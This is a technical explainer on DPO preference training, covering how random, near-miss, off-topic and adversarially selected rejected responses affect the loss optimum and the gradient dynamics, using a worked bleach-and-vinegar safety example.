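# Random versus adversarial rejected responses in preference-based training of language models

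## Preference pairs, pairwise losses and kinds of rejected response

In preference-based training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. The data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt, a *chosen response* and a *rejected response*. A person or another model has compared the two responses and judged the chosen one better. Developers use these pairs to make models more helpful and to make them handle risky questions safely.

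Suppose a user writes, "Bleach won't shift the mould on my bathroom tiles. What can I add to make it stronger?" The chosen response might be "Don't add anything. Bleach mixed with ammonia, or with acids such as vinegar, gives off toxic gas. Open a window, use the bleach alone, and rinse the tiles before you try another cleaner." The rejected response might be "Add a cup of white vinegar. The acid helps the bleach work into the grout. Leave it for twenty minutes, then wipe it off." Mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas, so an informed annotator can easily tell which response is better.

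The rejected response in a preference pair may be whatever the model happened to produce, or a developer may have selected it because it was dangerous or hard to tell from the chosen response. The source of the rejected response raises three questions. What does the training loss do with each kind of rejected response? If the tuned model separates chosen from rejected responses by a wide margin on a fixed set of pairs, what does that show about the safety of the responses it generates? Which responses must the data contain for any guarantee to hold?

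### From a comparison to a loss

Most pairwise training rests on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

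Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 2, that response has an 88% chance, whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. The model's assumptions about annotators can be wrong. For example, no set of rewards fits a group that tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The older route from comparisons to a tuned model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it started. In this setting the language model goes by the name of *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The starting point is the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the supervised fine-tuned model.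 The objective for the second stage is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

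Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This shows what $\beta$ does. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between them by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ permits large changes.

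Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. With the trainable policy in place of the optimal one, all that remains for each response is a ratio of two probabilities, $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A ratio of 2 means that the policy is twice as likely as the reference to write that response. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (winner and loser), the loss for one pair is

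$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. The KL penalty has not gone away: as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, it enters implicitly through the reference policy.

The loss is practical to compute because each pair needs only four log-probabilities (one for each of the two responses under each of the two policies) and the model generates no text during training. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) report in *Zephyr* that training runs for their chat model with 7 billion parameters typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. However, the loss depends on the responses in the dataset, which may be quite different from those the policy produces as training proceeds.

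### Implicit reward and reward margin

The quantity inside the loss has a name of its own. The *implicit reward* of a response is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y),$$

and the *reward margin* of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

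Invented log-probabilities for the bleach pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, show the arithmetic:

| Response | Log-probability, reference policy | Log-probability, tuned policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen ("Don't add anything…") | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected ("Add a cup of white vinegar…") | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$. Before training, the policy and reference were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$. If training had moved the margin in the wrong direction, to −0.5, the loss would have been 0.974. How strongly each pair changes the model depends on the gradient, the slope of this loss curve.

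A margin measures movement away from the reference policy. Halfway to the figures in the table, the log-probabilities might have been −41 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one. The margin would already be positive, at 0.3, but the policy would still be about 2.7 times as likely to write the dangerous answer as the safe one.

Papers also disagree about whether the margin should include $\beta$. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on picking hard rejected responses, defines the margin as the difference of log-ratios without $\beta$, which for the bleach pair is 5.0 instead of 0.5. Anyone who put 5.0 into the loss formula by mistake would get 0.007 and conclude that the model had almost fully learned the pair. *HPS* also uses a variant that subtracts 0.01 for each unit of length by which the chosen response exceeds the rejected one. The value of $\beta$ varies too.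 Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts common practice between 0.03 and 0.1. A margin is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the value of $\beta$ and whether the margin includes it.

Implicit rewards omit $\beta \log Z(x)$, which varies by prompt, so they cannot be used alone to rank responses to different prompts. They also depend on the reference policy in the denominator. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) run DPO in rounds and use the policy from the end of each round as the reference for the next. Each change of reference resets all margins to zero without changing the model.

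### Where rejected responses come from

There are six common ways to obtain a rejected response. The table gives an invented example of each for the bleach question, all paired with the same chosen response.

| Source | Pool and rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the model | Whatever the reference or current policy writes | "Try a stiff brush and leave the bleach on for ten minutes." |
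| Random lower-ranked candidate | Several answers already scored; any except the best | "It might be worth asking a professional cleaner." |
| Response to another prompt | Answers elsewhere in the dataset | "Heat the oven to 180 °C and grease the tin." |
| Lowest-scored candidate | Several answers already scored; the worst | "Tip in everything from under the sink and shut the door so the fumes can work." |
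| Near miss | Scored answers; one just below the best | The chosen response word for word, then: "Bathrooms can be such a chore!" |
| Adversarial search | Rewrites of the chosen response that a judge marks unsafe; the one with the largest loss | "Don't add ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. Vinegar is safe: open a window, add a cupful, and rinse the tiles afterwards." |

Rafailov and colleagues describe a standard recipe: sample two responses from the reference policy, ask annotators which is better, and use the other as the rejected response. In their experiment on film reviews, they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings, formed all six pairs from each set of four, and used a sentiment classifier to choose the better completion in each pair. The rejected response is not a random sample from the model, because it was selected as the worse of two. If a model gives dangerous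 advice in 10% of its answers, and annotators always prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, the rejected response is dangerous in 19% of pairs ($1 - 0.9^2$).

The responses often come from a model other than the one being trained. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used a public dataset whose responses came from an unknown language model, and they fine-tuned their own reference policy on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. Pan and colleagues analyse a setup where the chosen responses are fixed beforehand, the rejected ones are newly sampled from the current policy, and no annotator compares the two. As the policy improves, its rejected responses improve too, and the gap between the two responses in a pair shrinks.

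Using a random lower-ranked response as the rejected one requires several scored responses to each prompt. Tunstall and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written responses scored by GPT-4. They kept the top response as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They did this instead of always rejecting the lowest-scored response, to "encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging". Random selection was therefore the harder option here, whereas some papers use "random" as the name of the easy baseline. Their aim was helpfulness, and they state that the work does not consider safety.

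Responses to other prompts don't have to be generated, because the dataset already contains them. The oven answer is a good response for its own prompt, and only its topic is wrong here. A model can learn to rank such answers lower by detecting whether a response is about bathrooms, without learning anything about chlorine.

A developer who takes the lowest-scored candidate as the rejected response gets a wide gap in score, but the choice then depends entirely on the scorer. Chen and colleagues sampled several responses from the current policy and ranked them by the policy's own implicit reward, with the highest as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The chosen responses were 1,031 characters longer on average, so the rejected ones were picked in good part for being short. After the team added a length penalty to the score, the average difference fell to −21 characters.

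Some dataset builders require a minimum score gap instead. The procedure in *RS-DPO* (2024) samples several responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, scores them with a reward model, and keeps every pair whose scores differ by more than a threshold. For example, if four responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.25, the procedure keeps every pair except 0.9 and 0.8. The response scoring 0.4 is rejected in two of the five remaining pairs and chosen in one. "Chosen" means only "better than the other one", so if both responses in a pair are harmful, the loss trains the model to prefer the less harmful one. Zou and colleagues make the same criticism of losses that train on a full ranking of responses.

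The opposite choice is a near miss, or *hard rejected response*, which scores close to the chosen response although annotators or the scorer still put it lower. Zou and colleagues measure closeness by reward rather than wording, partly because they consider useful sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) impractical to obtain for generated responses. Two answers can earn almost the same reward with hardly a sentence in common, while changing a single word can make a safe answer dangerous, and a competent scorer should then score it far lower.

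Adversarial search goes looking for the worst case. With the chosen response fixed, the loss grows as the margin shrinks, so the rejected response that makes the loss largest within a set $S$ is the one with the highest implicit reward:

$$y_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{y \in S}\; \hat r_\theta(x,y).$$

Zou and colleagues use a worst case of this kind in their theory, with $S$ restricted to the responses ranked below the chosen one. Without this restriction, a search over all possible text would turn up excellent answers that the model has learned to favour, and training would then lower their probability. The search therefore needs a judge to confirm that any response it finds is worse than the chosen one.

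### Hard, harmful and adversarially selected

These three properties are often given one name, usually "hard negatives", but a rejected response can have almost any combination of them. It is hard for the loss when the policy's margin on the pair stays small or negative. It is harmful when its content violates the safety standard in use. "Adversarially selected" describes how somebody found the response, not what it contains.

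Four of the examples from the table make this concrete. Say that some way into training the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2, as before, and that the rejected responses have moved as follows (the numbers are again invented, with $\beta = 0.1$):

| Rejected response | Change in log-probability | Margin | Loss | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tip in everything… shut the door" | −30 | 3.20 | 0.040 | Yes |
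| Oven and tin | −12 | 1.40 | 0.220 | No |
| Chosen response plus "such a chore!" | +1.5 | 0.05 | 0.668 | No |
| "Vinegar is safe" | +3 | −0.10 | 0.744 | Yes |

The answer with the closed door could kill someone, and it is the easiest of the four to separate from the chosen response. The two share almost no wording, so training can make the dangerous answer less likely without disturbing the good one. The near miss is harmless but a little tiresome, and its loss has barely moved from the starting value of 0.693. It is identical to the chosen response until the chosen response ends. A language model computes the probability of a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the shared tokens contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel out of the margin. The margin therefore depends only on the probabilities of stopping there and of adding a remark about bathrooms.

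"Vinegar is safe" is both hard and harmful, which makes it the main concern for safety. Its tone, its advice about the window and most of its chemistry match the good answer. Whether a dataset builder would have flagged it as a near miss depends on the reward model used. One that accounted for chlorine would score it far below the chosen response, while one that judged mainly by tone would score the two about the same. Closeness in this outside score is also different from a small margin under the policy. Before the first training step, the policy margin is exactly zero for every pair, whether the error is blatant or subtle, so a builder cannot use the loss alone at that point to identify which rejected responses will be hard.

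Different responses can count as adversarial, depending on the candidate set and the goal of the search. Searching all four responses for the largest loss selects "Vinegar is safe". If that response is removed, the same search selects the harmless near miss. A search for the most dangerous content may well select the closed-door response instead, even though the model has the least left to learn from that pair.

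"Random" also has no clear meaning until the pool is specified. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about bleach in 1% of its answers, while 80% of the answers in a file collected by testers trying to provoke bad behaviour are dangerous. A uniform draw from either source gives a random rejected response, but a comparison of "random" with "adversarial" that used the testers' file for its random arm would have little in common with one that sampled from the model. The pool also determines which responses can appear in the data at all, and formal coverage conditions make that dependence precise.

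## Which policy the loss favours for a given source of rejected responses

The source of the responses does not affect which policy minimises the DPO loss if the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison, and the language model can represent the best policy exactly.

To see why, take two responses $a$ and $b$, and let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$. Some comparisons go each way, so the average loss on this pair is

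$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big),$$

where $m$ is the reward margin of $a$ over $b$. The average loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$. If 95% of annotators prefer $a$, the best margin is $\log 19$, or about 2.94. It is 2.94 whether the pair makes up a tenth of the dataset or a thousandth, because the pair's share of the data scales the loss curve without moving its lowest point. Under Bradley-Terry the best margin for every pair is the difference between two rewards, so a single policy can reach the lowest point for all pairs at once. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) arrives at a similar conclusion by treating DPO as the estimation of ratios. The reference model and the preference data together fix the ratio between the optimal policy's probabilities for any two responses, and matching all these ratios is enough to recover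 the policy.

This result applies when a developer selects pairs before annotators compare them and keeps each pair whichever response they prefer. The optimum then stays the same even if she searches for the hardest pairs. Many dataset builders instead score the responses first and always label the highest-scoring one as chosen. The data then no longer show how often people would have preferred that response, and the rule for picking the rejected response can change the optimum.

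### Chosen and rejected responses drawn independently

Pan and colleagues work out the optimum for a simple version of this situation. They assume that, for each prompt $x$, the chosen response is drawn from a distribution $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ and the rejected response is drawn independently from $\pi_l(y \mid x)$.

Two responses $a$ and $b$ can then meet in two ways. The builder draws $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Among the pairs that contain both, $a$ is therefore the chosen response with frequency

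$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ in the place of the reward. Putting that reward into the exact solution from the previous section gives the optimum:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

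Pan and colleagues prove the formula by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. The shorter proof, which counts how often each response wins, follows Won, Lee and colleagues (2025). *Differential Information*, their paper, uses it for chosen responses that come from the reference policy. The annotators need not follow the Bradley-Terry model here, since independent draws produce Bradley-Terry frequencies.

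The same policy also minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_w) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_l) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

so training pulls the policy towards the chosen distribution and away from the rejected one, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference. The safety or truth of a response affects the optimum only through how often the response turns up on each side. For this reason Pan and colleagues warn that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback may converge to very different policies.

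### A worked example

Suppose the model has four possible answers to the question about bleach. A is the safe answer. B is a near miss that adds the tiresome remark about chores to the safe answer. C is a bad answer that only suggests calling a professional cleaner, and D recommends vinegar. The reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The chosen distribution is 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so the scorer usually picks A but picks each of the others in one pair out of twenty. Setting $\beta = 1$ removes the exponent and makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

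If the rejected pool consists mostly of near misses, with proportions 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratios of chosen to rejected are 17, 0.059, 1 and 1. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 6.8, 0.018, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the table. The last column shows the probability A would get if the chosen responses were ordinary samples from the reference policy.

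| Rejected responses | Rejected distribution (A, B, C, D) | A | B | C | D | A, with chosen responses from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the reference policy | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| Mostly near misses | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.74 |
| Mostly off-topic | 0.001 each | 0.919 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.53 |
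| Mostly harmful | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.931 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.0008 | 0.55 |

When the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the rejected distribution and the reference policy cancel, so the optimal policy is the chosen distribution. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 10% to 5% and no further, because 5% of the chosen responses are harmful.

The near misses remove almost all of B's probability. C stays twice as likely as D, as it was in the reference, because each appears as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. D becomes rarer only because A takes up so much of the probability.

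In the off-topic row, 99.6% of rejected responses are about ovens and cake tins, which the reference policy almost never produces for this question. The four relevant answers are equally rare among the rejected responses, so these cannot favour one answer over another. The whole improvement comes from the chosen responses, which favour A over each of the others by 17 to 1.

Comparing A with D directly shows what each ingredient adds. The odds in favour of A are

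$$\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(D)} \;=\; \underbrace{4}_{\text{reference}} \times \underbrace{17}_{\text{chosen}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_l(D)}{\pi_l(A)}}_{\text{rejected}}.$$

The final factor is 1/4 for samples from the reference model, 1 for near misses, 1 for off-topic answers and 17 for the harmful pool. Sampling rejected responses from the reference model works against the safe answer, A, here. The model writes A most often, so A appears as a rejected response four times as often as D.

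### Do the chosen responses matter more?

Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They argue that two very different rejected distributions can lead to similar policies if they differ only on responses that are rare among the chosen ones. The near-miss and harmful pools fit that description, since they differ only on B and D, each of which makes up 5% of the chosen responses. The resulting policies write the safe answer 95.5% and 93.1% of the time. This difference might hardly show up on benchmarks of general ability, which Pan and colleagues use in their experiments.

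The two policies differ greatly in safety. About one in 71 answers from one policy recommends vinegar, compared with about one in 1,240 from the other. The argument that chosen responses dominate concerns the answers a model gives most often, but harmful answers are often rare.

They also argue that the chosen responses set a ceiling, and that a tuned model can't reasonably be expected to write much better answers than those it learned from. With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference policy, the ceiling is exact. In the other three rows of the table, the optimal policy exceeds it, giving A more than its 85% share of the chosen pool. A smaller $\beta$ takes the policy much further past the ceiling. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, and the odds of A against D in the first row become $4 \times 4.25^{10}$, or roughly 7.7 million to 1, even though one chosen response in twenty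 is harmful. The optimal policy can therefore be better than the average chosen response, but training doesn't help it towards a better answer that the chosen pool lacks.

### Rejected responses from the current policy

The calculation changes when the rejected responses are on-policy, meaning the current policy generates them. Pan and colleagues show that, if the chosen responses stay fixed, DPO then becomes almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on them.

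Each training pair pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. As long as margins are small, both pushes have a weight close to one half. For rejected responses that the policy itself has written, the downward pushes cancel on average:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

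The upward push on the chosen responses remains. The small differences in weight between pairs add a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and for small $\beta$ the result is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big).$$

The density-ratio formula gives a similar result. Setting $\pi_l$ equal to the policy and solving for the fixed point of training gives $\pi \propto \pi_w^{1/(1+\beta)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the four probabilities are about 0.825, 0.061, 0.059 and 0.055.

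With fresh samples, the probability of the harmful answer, D, therefore settles at 5.5%. At the same $\beta$, a fixed pool of samples from the reference policy would put the optimum below one in seven million, because D keeps appearing as a rejected response at the old rate however rarely the model now writes it. Fresh samples contain D less often as the model improves, until it is about as common among the rejected responses as among the chosen ones. A developer who uses fresh samples depends heavily on a clean set of chosen responses.

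### The ideal rejected distribution

Won and colleagues turn the question round. Suppose a developer has a target policy $\pi^*$ in mind and takes her chosen responses from the reference policy, which is roughly what happens when the reference has first been fine-tuned on them. Which rejected responses would make the target the optimum? Putting $\pi_w = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the density-ratio formula and solving for $\pi_l$ gives their answer:

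$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

They prove that no other rejected distribution works if the data cover every response. Their framework is named after the Differential Information Distribution, which is the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ scaled to sum to one. It describes how training should change the reference policy. The ideal rejected distribution shifts the reference policy in the opposite direction. At $\beta = 1$, the reference policy lies halfway between the rejected distribution and the target on a logarithmic scale.

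The formula gives quite different pools for different targets. The first target below is the chosen distribution from the worked example. The second keeps the original relative proportions of A, B and C and cuts the harmful answer from 10% to 0.1%.

| Target (A, B, C, D) | $\beta$ | Ideal rejected distribution (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.063, 0.602, 0.268, 0.067 |
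| 0.444, 0.333, 0.222, 0.001 | 1 | 0.033, 0.025, 0.017, 0.925 |
| 0.444, 0.333, 0.222, 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.377, 0.283, 0.189, 0.151 |

This bears on a dispute about how to build pairs. Some researchers want the widest possible gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, to give a strong signal. Others want small differences, to teach the model fine distinctions. Won and colleagues answer that neither contrast nor similarity is worth pursuing for its own sake. If a model already avoids dangerous advice but rambles, its developer should use mostly near misses as rejected responses. If it sometimes recommends vinegar, those answers should appear among the rejected responses far more often than they would in random samples from the model. This answer concerns the mixture of rejected responses across the dataset, and gives no rule for matching a particular rejected response with a particular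 chosen one, which many of the competing recipes address.

When the rejected responses come from the reference policy, only the chosen responses move the favoured policy away from the reference. The reverse holds in the case that Won and colleagues analyse, where the chosen responses come from the reference. The same ratio applies in both cases, so the formula alone cannot establish that either kind of response matters more in general.

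Won and colleagues acknowledge the main practical difficulty, which is that a developer cannot compute the ideal distribution without the target policy she is trying to find. They suggest approximating the distribution, for example by iterative refinement with strong teacher models.

The direct test of the theory used synthetic policies over 32 outcomes, with a chosen reference and target, and rejected outcomes sampled from the distribution that the formula prescribes. DPO came closer to the target than any of the four other preference losses tested. Because the test was built to satisfy the theorem's conditions, it confirms the algebra but does not show that real preference data meet those conditions. Experiments on existing instruction-following datasets support DPO's form of the reward, but their rejected responses were not sampled from the ideal distribution.

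### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently is the easiest to break. Suppose annotators compare only two responses, $a$ and $b$, and prefer $a$ in 80% of cases. With $\beta = 1$, the policy that minimises the loss multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by 4. But $a$ makes up 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, and for $b$ the shares are reversed, so the density-ratio formula would multiply the odds by 4 divided by 1/4, which is 16. The formula fails because the draws are not independent, since $b$ must be rejected whenever $a$ is chosen. Pan and colleagues say only that their formula matches the Bradley-Terry optimum "in certain cases".

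Most deliberate methods of picking rejected responses create links of this kind. A near miss may share nearly all its words with the chosen response, and an adversarial search may start by rewriting the chosen response. If a judge also ensures that the chosen response is always the better one, A never loses to D, and there is no finite optimal margin between them. The worked example has a finite optimum only because the scorer's mistakes cause every answer to appear as both chosen and rejected.

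Exact optimization is also unrealistic because a language model cannot set the probability of each response separately, since the same parameters affect all of them. The key question in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is how closely the available policies can approximate the true log-odds of preference. A model that cannot match the log-odds for every pair has to compromise between pairs, so the mixture of pairs affects which policy the loss favours, even if the annotators follow Bradley-Terry perfectly.

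Training also stops long before it reaches an optimum of several million to one. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, find that both the convergence of DPO and its set of solutions depend on the distribution that generates the responses. In their simplified model, more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient and make learning more effective. Two sources of pairs with the same ideal optimum can therefore produce different models in a real training run.

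According to Pan and colleagues, training raises the probability of a response that wins more often in the data than the current policy predicts, and lowers the probability of one that wins less often. At the start, the policy predicts 50% for every pair. With the near-miss pool, C and D each win exactly half the time, so the first step doesn't directly change the probability of either, whether or not it is harmful. D loses probability only as a side effect of changes to A and B.

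Finally, the formulas assume unlimited data for each prompt. The recipe of Tunstall and colleagues produces only one pair per prompt, so the chosen response has won its only comparison and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, the loss can reach its minimum whatever the probability of the chosen response.

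Even a large dataset may contain few of the comparisons that matter. In the off-topic row of the first table, only 9 pairs in 10,000 compare A with D, and the odds of 68 to 1 between them depend largely on those pairs. Small values of $\beta$ make the problem worse because the exponent magnifies errors. Among 1,000 chosen responses to the bleach question, D would appear about 50 times, give or take 7. An error of that size, roughly 14%, changes the optimal odds by a factor of about 3.6 when $\beta = 0.1$. One chosen response per prompt is too few to estimate these frequencies for each prompt, so the result depends on how the model generalises from similar questions.

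## How training steps differ for easy and hard rejected responses

Because training stops well short of the optimum, the tuned model depends on what each step does. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

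Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same weight $\sigma(-m)$ on both terms, where $m$ is the reward margin with $\beta$ included. All margins start at zero, so every pair starts with weight 0.5, whether the rejected response is easy or hard. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Easy and hard pairs differ in how quickly their weights fall.

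### Why easy pairs stop teaching

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the pair's own margin by about

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2, \qquad \lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2 = \lVert g_w \rVert^2 + \lVert g_l \rVert^2 - 2\,g_w \cdot g_l.$$

When the two responses have little in common, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is small, so raising the probability of one has little effect on the other. The gradients of nearly identical responses point in almost the same direction, so a change that raises the probability of one also raises that of the other. A shared opening cancels out of the gradient, just as it does out of the margin. Tokens after the first difference cancel only partly, because their contexts are similar but not identical.

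Suppose each gradient has a squared length of 100. The squared length of the difference is 200 for an easy pair whose gradients have an inner product of 0, and 10 for a near-identical pair whose gradients have an inner product of 95, so the near-identical pair's margin starts out growing 20 times more slowly. The table shows how the margins of two such pairs change, assuming that the first update adds 0.01 to the easy pair's margin and 0.0005 to the near-identical pair's, and that the gradients keep their lengths.

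| Updates on each pair | Easy pair: margin | Easy pair: weight | Near-identical pair: margin | Near-identical pair: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 420 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 7,620 | 5.0 | 0.007 | 1.9 | 0.13 |

After 420 updates, the easy pair still moves the parameters slightly more than the near-identical pair, since less of its gradient cancels. By the last row, it moves them about a quarter as much. Training on a dataset full of easy pairs therefore uses most of the computing time on examples that barely change the model, which is one reason to pick hard rejected responses by reward score.

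However, a high weight doesn't prove that a pair is worth learning. If an annotator labels a pair the wrong way round and the model learns the correct ranking from other pairs, the margin turns negative and the weight rises above 0.5, reaching 0.73 at a margin of −1. The weight also doesn't depend on how dangerous the rejected response is.

A larger $\beta$ also makes a pair saturate earlier. If the two log-ratios differ by 20, the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12 when $\beta = 0.1$, but the margin is 10 and the weight is about 0.00005 when $\beta = 0.5$.

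### The squeezing effect

A training step with a low weight still pushes the rejected response down, which can do harm elsewhere. The main side effect is that pushing down an already unlikely response moves probability mainly to the most likely one. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ that add up to one. In the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analyse, a gradient step of size $\eta$ against token $y$ changes the logits to

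$$z' = z + \eta\,(p - e_y),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for token $y$ and 0 for all the others. The step lowers the logit of $y$, and it raises every other logit in proportion to the probability that token already has.

The table shows one training step of size 1 for the first word of an answer to the question about bleach, assuming the model has only three options for that word.

| | "Vinegar" | "Nothing" | "Butter" |
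|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| After a step against "Butter" | 0.777 | 0.222 | 0.0002 |
| After a step against "Vinegar" | 0.562 | 0.437 | 0.001 |

The step against "Butter", an irrelevant answer, raised the probability of "Vinegar", the dangerous answer, by 0.077. "Butter" had almost no probability to lose, so 99% of that gain came from "Nothing", the safe answer. If "Nothing" had started at 0.700, the same step would have made the model safer, because squeezing reinforces whichever answer the model already prefers. The step against "Vinegar" has the desired effect, moving nearly all the lost probability to "Nothing".

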